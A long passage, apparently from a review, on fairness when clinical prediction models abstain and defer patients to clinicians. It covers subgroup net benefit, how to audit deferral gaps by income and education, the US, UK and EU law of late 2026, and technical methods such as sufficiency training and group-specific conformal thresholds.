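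Set coverage was not consistently lower for less-educated groups. With the pooled threshold, the two worst-covered groups were Black and Hispanic college graduates. A comparison by education alone would combine these two groups with white graduates, whose coverage was close to the target.

### Subgroup net benefit

All the measures so far compare rates, and a clinic can equalise rates by levelling down. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose measuring how much each group's health gains from a model, and then trying to raise the group that is worst off. Their formula is:

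subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × (true positives − t ÷ (1 − t) × false positives) ÷ group size

Here t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, which is different from a threshold for abstention. For lung cancer screening they set t at 1.5%, which means finding one cancer is worth about 66 unnecessary scans. The factor λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 for useless to 1 for completely effective. They set it at 0.2 because they estimated that screening reduces lung cancer deaths by 20%.

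The score is 1 for a group in which nobody has the disease, and 0 for a group in which everyone has it and nobody gets treatment. The usual net benefit formula leaves out prevalence, so a policy of treating nobody scores 0 for every group, even though it does more harm to a group with more disease.

For example, suppose 67 out of 10,000 people in a deprived area will develop lung cancer. With no screening, the subgroup net benefit is 9,933 per 10,000. A model then selects 1,025 people for scans, including 40 of the 67. The 985 unnecessary scans cancel out the value of 15 of those 40, leaving 25. Multiplying 25 by 0.2 gives a gain of 5, which raises the net benefit to 9,938.

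These invented counts match what Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found for the most deprived fifth of about 480,000 UK Biobank volunteers. Their model raised the score in every fifth, from 9,933 to 9,938 in the most deprived and from 9,975 to 9,976 in the least deprived, which narrowed the gap between those two from 42 to 38 per 10,000. The improvement was small and went mostly to the people with the most disease.

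The team also simulated screening a random 5% of people. This also narrowed the gaps slightly, but it did so by harming every group with unnecessary scans. In a second example, on type 2 diabetes, random selection narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants by 25 per 10,000 and again left both groups worse off. These policies are worse than doing nothing when judged by their benefit to each group, but they would count as progress if judged only by the gaps between groups.

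If resources are unlimited, a clinic can use the best available model and threshold for each group, so helping the worst-off group need not conflict with helping everyone. The two goals can conflict when resources are limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared ways of choosing whom to screen if a health service could scan only 3% of people. Among the policies that could not improve one goal without worsening the other, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8 per 10,000. Giving priority to deprived patients would therefore have reduced the benefit to the whole population very little.

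The formula does not include abstention, but a clinic could add it by counting true and false positives after the fallback decision and then subtracting the burden of deferral. Suppose the screening model also defers 400 of the 10,000 people in the deprived area, and 100 deferrals are as bad as one untreated cancer. Deferral then subtracts 4 per 10,000 from the gain of 5, leaving 1. Someone has to put a value on a lost shift or a long journey to do this calculation, and the result may depend heavily on that value.

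In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues also argue for judging models by their benefit to each group. They studied models that estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease to help doctors decide who should take statins. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illnesses, not by income. Training the models to perform more equally across groups typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training with good calibration and a suitable treatment threshold.

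Their conclusion assumes that the records are equally accurate for every group and that limited capacity does not affect the choice of threshold. Either assumption could fail for lower-income patients. In the earlier example of undiagnosed dementia, the records would count the cleaner as a healthy person the model had correctly left alone. Her missed diagnosis would lower the recorded prevalence in her group and raise its subgroup net benefit.

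## How to audit abstention by income and education

An equity audit is a planned comparison of a system's errors, abstentions and burdens across patient groups. Ordinary fairness checks of medical models are narrower and don't show what happens to patients after the model abstains. Some score only the cases the model answers, which leaves out clinicians' errors on deferred cases. Others force the model to answer every case, so the result is the same whether the clinic defers 5% of a group or 50%.

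### How rare such audits are

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of healthcare AI that compared groups of patients. Demographic variables such as sex, race or age were used in 66 studies (90%), and socioeconomic ones in 14 (19%). Six used insurance type, five used income and five used education. The 19% is slightly too high, because the review counts smoking and self-reported health as socioeconomic. The search also required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it mostly found studies by researchers who were already thinking about bias.

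Many studies do not compare a model's performance across patient groups. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that 105 of 121 studies (86.8%) did not address whether the model worked equally well for different patients. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, 95.5% of which lacked demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them. Neither count covers abstention, so audits of abstention by income or education must be even rarer.

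### Choosing the groups

Interviews can help an auditor decide where to draw the lines between income and education groups, and which other patients a deferral might harm. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care, which flag unnecessary blood tests, screen for a rare heart condition and predict readmissions. The interviews identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by socioeconomic or clinical circumstances. The same approach might lead a clinic to compare hourly-paid patients with salaried ones, or patients with and without a car.

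The interviews can miss the patients who matter most to the audit, those who gave up on the hospital after a deferral. Stanford recruited its interviewees through its own partnership programme, and patients who gave up on the hospital are unlikely to belong to it.

Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. It is better to name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

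### Obtaining income and education data

The most direct way to get education and income data is to ask patients. Asking about schooling at registration takes a few seconds, and the answer rarely changes in adulthood. Income changes more often, and people are less willing to report it.

Even when clinics ask for demographic data, the answers may be recorded late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, tracked when race appeared in the records of 5.3 million US primary care patients. It appeared late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. Patients with late entries were older and sicker and had more visits, so an early audit would have left out many of the people who used care most.

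The researchers then reconstructed how an audit of the first quarter of 2018 would have looked just after the quarter ended, when 41% of patients had no recorded race. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients seemed to have almost the same rate of high blood pressure, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. Estimating race from names and addresses did not reliably correct such errors.

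The study did not cover income or education, but the same delays probably affect both. It also excluded about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded in a usable form. An auditor should treat patients with missing income or education data as a separate group and report how often the model defers them.

An area index fills the gaps but shrinks the differences. Suppose a model defers 40% of lower-income patients and 20% of everyone else, wherever they live. In the areas that the index labels deprived, 60% of patients have low incomes, compared with 15% elsewhere. The auditor will see deferral rates of 32% in deprived areas (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%) and 23% elsewhere:

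apparent gap = true gap × (60% − 15%) = 20 points × 0.45 = 9 points

The auditor can estimate those two percentages and correct the gap by asking a random sample of patients about their income. The correction fails if living in a deprived area affects deferral independently of income, for example because the local clinic has an old scanner.

Some people object to collecting income and education data because of privacy. Patients have some reason to worry about how a hospital will use their answers, since language models in the Mount Sinai study recommended different tests for patients labelled high-income and low-income. A hospital can reduce the risk by storing the answers where neither the model nor the clinician can see them, and by not publishing results for very small groups. The objection is strongest in a small clinic, where someone might recognise a patient from income, age and diagnosis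 alone.

Cost is a weaker objection, because a random sample is enough to find a large gap. Some hospitals also have to gather similar data already. According to Gosciak and colleagues, California requires hospitals to submit annual equity reports that break down health outcomes by race and other characteristics. In Denmark, researchers could link national registers to income and education without asking anyone. Where no such registers exist, asking a sample seems a reasonable compromise, although those who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree.

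### Fixing the threshold and the comparison in advance

The auditor should write down the model version, the threshold, the groups and the size of gap that would count as a problem before seeing any results by group. A vendor that tried many versions and reported the one with the smallest gap would make its product look fairer than it is, perhaps without intending to. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) used German employment records to build 900 versions of models that predict long-term unemployment, and applied conformal prediction to each. Ordinary design choices changed how uncertain the predictions were for groups defined by gender and nationality.

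The plan also needs a comparison with current care. A clinic can use its own records from before it adopted the model, but other things may have changed since, as they did at Johns Hopkins during the pandemic. Randomly assigning clinics avoids this problem but takes longer and needs many clinics.

A cheaper option is a silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its output. This shows which patients the model would defer and how often clinicians are wrong about them in ordinary work. It can't show how clinicians behave when they know the model has abstained, and that knowledge changed treatment decisions in the respiratory failure study.

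### Measuring the abstention gap

The auditor needs a log of every case to calculate the measures described earlier. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that it include the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether and why the human agreed with the prediction. The log should also give the dates of the deferral and the final decision. It will not include patients' bus fares or lost pay, so someone has to ask them about those.

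The next problem is the number of patients. Suppose the model defers 25% of lower-income patients and 20% of higher-income patients. If a and b are the two deferral rates, and n and m are the numbers of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n + b(1 − b) ÷ m)

| Lower-income patients | Higher-income patients | Measured gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
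| 200 | 200 | 5 points | −3.2 to 13.2 points |
| 200 | 2,000 | 5 points | −1.3 to 11.3 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 5 points | 2.4 to 7.6 points |

With 200 patients in each group, the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 13 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rates are equal. Adding 1,800 higher-income patients helps only slightly, because the smaller group limits precision. A large gap is easier to detect. If the rates were 40% and 20%, 200 patients in each group would give an interval of about 11 to 29 points.

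An auditor needs more patients to estimate error rates than to estimate deferral rates. If the model answers for 150 of the 200 lower-income patients, and 10% of those 150 are sick, the auditor has only 15 patients from which to estimate the false negative rate. If the model misses 6 of them, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 65%.

Intersecting groups are even smaller. If a third of the 200 left school early, and a quarter of those are Black, about 17 people are in both groups. Hospitals can pool their data, but patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 2,000 patients from four hospitals provide less information than 2,000 from forty.

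### Following deferred patients to an outcome

Clinics often have no outcome for the patients who never return, and these patients may be mostly from one group. This table extends the earlier invented example, in which 100 of the 400 deferred lower-income patients did not return:

| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 200 | 400 |
| Did not return | 10 | 100 |
| Errors among those who returned | 19 | 60 |
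| Fallback error, counting only those who returned | 10% | 20% |
| Fallback error if none of the missing patients is sick | 9.5% | 15% |
| Fallback error if all the missing patients are sick | 14.5% | 40% |

The gap in fallback error could be anything from 0.5 to 30.5 percentage points, and the clinic can't narrow that range from its records alone. Suppose it then traces a random 50 of the 100 missing lower-income patients, offers them a test at a convenient place, and finds that 15 are sick. It can estimate that about 30 of the 100 are sick, with an interval of roughly 21 to 39, which puts the group's fallback error between 20% and 25%. This removes most of the uncertainty, but only if nearly everyone in the sample agrees to the test.

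Insurance claims and other hospitals' records may reveal some outcomes more cheaply, but they work least well for uninsured patients and those who have stopped seeking care.

The auditor also has to check some of the patients whom the model cleared, because its confident errors would otherwise go unnoticed. In eye screening, a grader can reread a random sample of photographs without troubling the patients. For dementia, the clinic would have to invite people for a memory test that most of them would turn out not to need.

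### Repeating the audit after deployment

Results from the first month may not last, because clinicians get used to the tool, the vendor updates the model, and a manager may raise the threshold when the queue for specialists gets too long. The hospital should repeat the audit at fixed intervals and after every update, with the same groups and definitions, so that a change in the results reflects a change in care. This requires the vendor to tell the hospital about updates.

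The model can also change the records used to audit it. Patients it clears may have fewer tests afterwards, so their missed illnesses are less likely to be recorded. A later audit could then find fewer errors even if the model had not improved. The random checks of cleared patients protect against this.

### Finding local pockets of miscalibration

Comparing income groups can miss a smaller set of patients for whom the model is badly overconfident, because opposite errors cancel in the average. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for finding such sets, called pockets.

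The method uses one part of the data to find pockets of similar patients and another to test them. It first trains a random forest to predict the outcome. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of questions. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. The method links each patient to about 30 of the most similar patients, keeps only the mutual links, and divides the resulting network into pockets. A second set of pockets, based on a simpler regression, catches errors that follow a single strong predictor. Neither set uses race, sex or the model's own errors.

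The researchers then freeze the pockets and calculate two quantities for each one on the test data:

local error = average of (predicted outcome − actual outcome) in the pocket

local gap = local error for one group − local error for another group in the same pocket

A comparison needs at least 100 patients in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, each group must also have at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. The method reports smaller groups as untested. It also widens the confidence intervals to account for the number of comparisons, with a target of a 5% chance of any false alarm.

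In 15 of 17 simulations with an error planted in one group's predictions, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative. It did worse in separate tests where the planted error was unrelated to the outcome. When patients came from 150 units such as hospitals, the rate of false alarms about local error rose to 9%.

The researchers also applied it to synthetic data based on a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra support. The algorithm's score predicts cost, so they converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall, the prediction nearly matched the observed number, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data. It was too high for the four healthier pockets.

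That pocket contained 49% of Black patients and 33% of white patients. Within it, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. If a group is concentrated where the model is wrong about everyone, the developer needs to fix the model for that kind of patient. But if the model is more wrong about one group than about similar patients in another, the cause may be how the records describe that group.

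Modenesi and colleagues compared groups by race and sex, but a hospital that had recorded income or education could use those instead. Their method measures calibration, so it can suggest where a threshold would accept too many errors, but it doesn't count abstentions. Because it relies on recorded outcomes, it would also miss a cleaner whose dementia was never diagnosed.

The paper suggests that a hospital could send new patients for human review if they fall in a pocket where the method flagged underestimation. This could create a new gap in deferral rates, since 50% of Black patients and 33% of white patients in the synthetic data were in such a pocket.

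### The law in late 2026

Discrimination law often does not cover income or education. An income gap may still matter legally if it is also a gap by race, disability or age, which is a reason for an audit to record those characteristics too.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists protected characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a confidence threshold could lead to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The disadvantage might be a slower and less consistent decision. An organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model. Their case studies concern credit and reoffending, so applying their argument to healthcare is an inference.

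They consider it legally safer to show an uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it. It is less clear whether this is also medically safer. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians did slightly better when the model withheld certain predictions, most of which were wrong, than when it showed them. But it showed them without a warning, so the study did not test this proposal.

UK public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they act. Sargeant and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof of bias. By the same reasoning, an NHS hospital could breach the duty by buying a model without asking how well calibrated it is for different racial groups. Scotland and Wales also require public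 bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage in strategic decisions, which comes closer to protecting people by income than the equality duty does.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them further.

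In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended it to "patient care decision support tools", which include predictive models. The text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A tool that uses income or education but none of the listed characteristics seems to fall outside the duty to identify tools, though the ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

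Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* says it is uncertain how the health department will enforce the rule, because the department has been reorganised and guidance has been deleted. In June 2026 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule's gender identity provisions, which a court had struck down (LeadingAge, *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*). The other provisions remain in force (PRIA, *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*).

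A new rule under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, may matter more for abstention. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will no longer use disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral policy with unequal effects, to determine discrimination. A single confidence threshold that defers more Black patients is an example of such a policy. The change will probably make it harder for patients to challenge an income gap on the grounds that it falls mainly on one racial group.

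Hospitals are also losing a source of information about the models they buy. Starting in January 2025, developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, validation and known risks (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These included whether the tool used data on demographics or social determinants of health, such as housing and income (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

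The HTI-5 rule, issued in October 2026, removes this requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The government scaled back its original proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28 (the text is in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)). After that, a hospital that wants to know whether a vendor tested its model on lower-income patients may have to require that information in the contract.

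## Methods for making abstention fairer

If an audit finds that abstention leaves one group worse off, the developer can retrain the model, change the rule for when it abstains, or change how the system chooses between the model and a clinician. The hospital can also improve the care that deferred patients receive. Researchers have tested most of the technical methods on groups defined by sex, race or age, so applying the results to income or education is an inference.

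### Training for sufficiency

Group DRO, the training method that Jones and colleagues tried, concentrates on the group with the largest loss. Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aimed instead for confidence scores that mean the same thing in every group. The early layers of a neural network turn an X-ray or a medical record into a list of numbers called learned features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. The features satisfy the sufficiency criterion if patients with the same features are equally likely to have the disease, whichever group they belong to:

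P(disease | features, group A) = P(disease | features, group B)

Such features let a developer build a score that is calibrated within each group. Lee and colleagues proved that raising the threshold on such a score increases selective accuracy in every group. A higher threshold removes the least confident answers, which are also the most likely to be wrong when the score is calibrated.

For example, suppose a model is calibrated in two groups of 200 patients. In the lower-income group, its confidence is 0.6 for 100 patients and 0.9 for the other 100, so it is right about 75% of them. In the higher-income group, its confidence is 0.6 for 20 patients and 0.9 for 180, so it is right about 87%. If the model defers every case below a confidence of 0.8, its accuracy on the patients it still predicts for rises to 90% in both groups. However, it defers half of the lower-income patients and only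 a tenth of the higher-income ones. The guarantee allows this difference because it covers accuracy but not the share of each group that is deferred.

To push the features towards sufficiency, the method trains a separate small classifier for each group on the shared features. It then compares how well two classifiers predict each patient's outcome, one for the patient's own group and one for a group chosen at random:

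penalty = average of (log probability of the true outcome from the own-group classifier − log probability from the random-group classifier)

If the group makes no difference, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, training alternates between adjusting the features to reduce the penalty and refitting the group classifiers. The developer needs group labels for the training data but not for new patients.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table gives a summary of accuracy over all levels of coverage (1 is perfect) and the gap in precision (the share of positive answers that are right) between two groups.

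| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: group DRO | Accuracy: sufficiency | Precision gap: ordinary | Precision gap: group DRO | Precision gap: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

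The sufficiency method had the smallest gap on every dataset. On the chest X-rays, it halved the gap without reducing accuracy, while group DRO widened the gap.

The Adult result is a reason to worry about levelling down, because the gap almost disappeared but accuracy fell by more than 4 points. Some people probably got worse answers so that the groups would be more alike. Accuracy rose on the other three datasets, so this loss is not inevitable. The team had also made the Adult data unusually biased by removing all but 50 high earners of one sex. A clinic can guard against levelling down by comparing both the gap and each group's accuracy before and after the change.

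The X-ray result is less reassuring for untreated patients than it looks. According to Lee and colleagues, the model performs worst on images with a support device and no effusion, where it raises false alarms. Jones and colleagues were worried about patients with an effusion and no device, whose disease the model missed. Precision does not count these missed effusions because they are negative predictions.

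Sufficiency also depends on accurate records. In the invented dementia example, the model's confidence matched the recorded rates in both income groups, so it met the criterion as measured from the records. But missing diagnoses had made it more confident about lower-income patients than about higher-income patients with the same actual risk.

### Selective regression

Some medical models predict a number, such as a patient's costs next year. In selective regression, the model also predicts the variance, which measures how far the true number is likely to be from the prediction. The model abstains when the variance is too high.

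Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that abstention can harm a minority group. They predicted annual medical expenses for 1,000 people, 338 of them men. As the model abstained more often, the average squared error of its remaining predictions fell for women but rose for men.

They reproduced the problem in a simulation with two inputs between 0 and 1, in which 90% of people belonged to the majority. The two groups differed only in how unpredictable their outcomes were:

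majority: variance = 0.1 × first input + 0.15 × second input

minority: variance = 0.1 × first input + 0.15 × (1 − second input)

A model trained on both groups mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it is most confident when the second input is low, which is where minority cases are least predictable. With the first input fixed at 0.5, the average squared error is 0.125 in both groups if the model answers every case. If it answers only the half with the lowest predicted variance, the error falls to 0.0875 for the majority but rises to 0.1625 for the minority.

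Few clinic visits may indicate predictable costs for people who can easily see a doctor, but provide very little information about those who can't afford to go. A model trained mainly on people with easy access would then be most confident in its predictions for some of the patients it has the least information about.

Shah and colleagues propose a fairness condition called monotonic selective risk, under which no group's error may rise as coverage falls. They prove that sufficiency guarantees this, and that a weaker condition does too: the predicted value and variance must be correct on average within each group for people with the same features.

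They designed a training method for each condition. On the insurance data, the sufficiency method reduced men's error, summarised across all coverage levels, from 0.0442 to 0.0167. The other method, compared with a different baseline, reduced it from 0.0175 to 0.0120. The gap in error between men and women also shrank, but the test set had only 200 people, and the gap varied a lot between training runs.

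In a second test, models predicted violent crime rates in US communities. Sufficiency training lowered the error for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black from 0.0345 to 0.0296, and raised it slightly for the others, from 0.0040 to 0.0045. Improving predictions for one group while slightly worsening them for the other is easier to defend than levelling down.

### Setting an error limit for each group

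A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it may be able to change the thresholds. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a way to choose thresholds that limit the error rate in each group. Imagine a clinic that wants at most 10% of the model's answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence that every limit holds. It would proceed as follows:

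1. Collect past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, and define three groups: lower-income patients, higher-income patients and all patients.
2. Divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups, which leaves about 1.7% for each. This is called a Bonferroni correction.
3. Try many thresholds in each income group. At each one, count the answers and the errors, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate that has only a 1.7% chance of being too low.
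4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the upper limit is no more than 10%. If no threshold qualifies, the group has none of its own.
5. Set the threshold for all patients last, using only the cases that the income groups' thresholds left unanswered.
6. For a new patient, try the threshold for the patient's income group, then the one for all patients. Abstain if the confidence is too low for both.

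Suppose the clinic has 200 past cases from lower-income patients. At a threshold of 0.8, the model answers 120 and gets 12 wrong. The measured error rate is exactly 10%, but its upper limit is about 17%, so this threshold fails. At 0.9, the model answers 80 and gets 2 wrong. The upper limit is then just over 9%, so this threshold passes. If the threshold for all patients accepts none of the remaining cases, the group's coverage falls from 60% to 40%.

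This loss of coverage is a serious objection to group error limits. The stricter threshold defers 40 more patients, and the model was wrong about 10 of them. If clinicians are wrong about 20% of these patients, they will make 8 errors, so the 40 extra deferrals prevent only 2 errors. That is worthwhile only if a deferral does less than a twentieth of the harm of an error. A deferral that requires only a second reading during the same visit might meet this standard, but one that causes a patient to lose a day's pay probably would not.

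Small groups have a further problem. If the model makes no errors in n answers, and d is the permitted chance of failure for each group, the upper limit is:

upper limit = 1 − d^(1/n)

With three groups, the clinic needs at least 39 error-free answers per group to show that the group's error rate is below 10%. With 12 groups by race and education, plus one for all patients, it needs 53 per group. For groups with fewer cases, the clinic has to use the shared threshold.

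The shared threshold also weakens the error limit for larger groups. A patient who fails the lower-income threshold can still get an answer by passing the threshold for all patients. That threshold limits only the average error rate across everyone who passes it, so the rate could be higher among the lower-income patients who do. A clinic that wants a firm limit for a group should use only that group's threshold for its members.

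Salem and colleagues tested the method on science exam questions grouped by difficulty, using three small language models. With a single threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them and got 7.0% of those answers wrong, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials. With the group method, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell to 48%. Only 1.8% of those answers were wrong, so the model withheld many answers it could have given without exceeding the limit.

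The case for separate thresholds is stronger when the mix of cases changes. When hard questions rose from a third of the test to half, a single threshold broke the limit in 47% of trials, while separate thresholds for each level of difficulty never did. A clinic that starts treating more patients from a badly served group could have the same problem with a single threshold.

Wrong labels in the past cases can distort the thresholds. When the team randomly changed 10% of the labels, coverage fell from 85% to 9%, because the model seemed to make more errors than it did. Undiagnosed illness would have the opposite effect, because the clinic would count some missed cases as correct predictions and set the threshold too low.

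Group-specific thresholds also require the clinic to know each new patient's income group, which many clinics do not record. In some places, discrimination law may forbid a clinic to treat patients with the same score differently because of race or sex. Thresholds based on income or education may be easier to defend because these laws often do not cover those traits. Training methods such as those of Lee and Shah avoid much of this difficulty because they use group labels only during development.

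### Other rules for withholding answers

A simpler remedy would be to improve the confidence score and keep one threshold. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compared several scores on standard fairness datasets. A simple score based on the predicted probability was more consistent and better calibrated than more complicated ones, including the one used in Black and colleagues' selective ensembles. Even with better scores, abstention reduced error but not the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups. That imbalance matters less in diagnosis than in lending, because a medical model should find more disease in groups where it is more common.

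Abstention can also make some kinds of fairness possible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) cites Schreuder and Chzhen's (2021) finding that a model that has to answer every case cannot always satisfy conditions such as equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Lenders and colleagues note that Schreuder and Chzhen's method handles only one characteristic with two values, so it could not compare three levels of education or combine income with race. O'Neill and Costello also describe algorithms by Yin and colleagues (2024) that learn which cases to abstain on while keeping abstentions balanced across groups.

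Equal abstention may be the wrong goal if one group's cases are harder. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, try to prevent unnecessary abstention in each group instead. Their benchmark is a pair of simple rules, one that never raises a false alarm and one that never misses a case. The pair gives an answer when the two rules agree and abstains when they disagree. For every group on a list, including overlapping ones such as "lower-income" and "over 75", the method guarantees that:

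share of all patients who are in the group and deferred ≤ lowest share that any such pair achieves + ε

The overall error rate is also at most ε, a small number the developer chooses. To achieve this, the developer trains a model that is calibrated overall and whose average predictions are accurate across the groups and simple rules. The model answers only when its predicted probability of disease is very close to 0 or 1.

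The guarantee is weak for small groups because ε is a share of all patients. If ε is 1% and a group makes up 5% of patients, all the permitted errors and unnecessary deferrals could fall in that group, each affecting a fifth of its members. If no simple rules can separate sick from healthy patients in a group with poor records, the benchmark itself abstains on nearly everyone in that group. The main paper's experiments use synthetic data, so they do not show how often this would happen with real patients.

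The same paper extends Chow's rule in a way that could be useful to hospitals. From one suitably calibrated model, a developer can calculate the best abstention rule for many different sets of costs without retraining. Suppose any error costs 1, and deferral costs 0.3 for a sick patient, who is harmed by the delay, and 0.1 for a healthy one. If p is the probability of disease:

expected cost of deferral = 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.2p

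If p is the probability of disease, answering "no disease" has an expected loss of p, which is lower than the expected loss from deferral when p is below 0.125. Answering "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than that of deferral when p is above 0.75. The model should abstain between these two thresholds. If the hospital later introduced same-day reviews, it could enter the lower losses for deferral and get a new rule immediately.

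Lenders and colleagues designed a system called IFAC that withholds predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. It first searches the model's predictions for patterns, such as a combination of race, sex and occupation that gets far more unfavourable predictions than others in the same occupation. If a person fits such a pattern, IFAC looks up the ten most similar people in a favoured group and the ten most similar outside it. It flags the prediction as unfair if the shares with a good outcome differ by more than 30 percentage points. What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

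| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction not flagged | Keep | Abstain |
| Prediction flagged as unfair | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

On the census income data described earlier, IFAC cut the gap in false negative rates to 20 points, half the gap under ordinary abstention, but was 3 points less accurate. IFAC also shows the reviewer why it flagged a case. One woman was compared with apparently similar white men who mostly had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her "low income" prediction. Another woman's matches had the same education and hours as she did, so a reviewer might overrule the prediction. The team did not test how reviewers would use these explanations.

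IFAC would need substantial changes for medical use. It could harm patients by reversing an uncertain diagnosis, without anyone reviewing the case, because similar people in another group had a different outcome. A difference between groups may also be real. If poorer patients have more lung disease than richer patients of the same age, a model that predicts this is not necessarily unfair.

O'Neill and Costello propose a rule that groups people with identical recorded characteristics and tests whether the data are compatible with giving everyone in the group the same answer, rather than applying a confidence threshold. If 51 out of 100 people in a group have the outcome, the data rule out both "yes" for everyone and "no" for everyone, so the model abstains. If 3 out of 6 have it, the group is too small to rule out either answer, so the model bases its decision on larger groups that include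 these people.

Small minorities are therefore not deferred just because they are few, as can happen with a confidence threshold. But they may get an answer based mainly on data from other people. In the Adult census data, 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses might be better off with a clinician.

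The rule abstained on 10% of people in a dataset about reoffending, 11% in one about bank marketing and 50% in the Adult data. It was more accurate than three other models on the people it gave answers for. However, O'Neill and Costello tested it on the same data they used to build it, so its accuracy on new people is unknown.

In screening, the rule could make the model defer a very large number of patients. In the invented dementia example, 80 of 1,000 higher-income patients and 40 of 1,000 lower-income patients have recorded dementia. If the patients within each group had otherwise identical records, both rates would be high enough to rule out "no dementia" for everyone at the significance levels that O'Neill and Costello used. The model would then defer all 2,000 patients, giving memory tests to the cleaner and to 1,800 people without dementia.

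### Fairness in learning to defer

Methods that judge only the model's predictions ignore how well the clinician would do. In *Predict Responsibly*, the early paper on learning to defer, Madras and colleagues included fairness in the training of the whole system. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, the training penalised differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, but the system needed to know each new patient's group.

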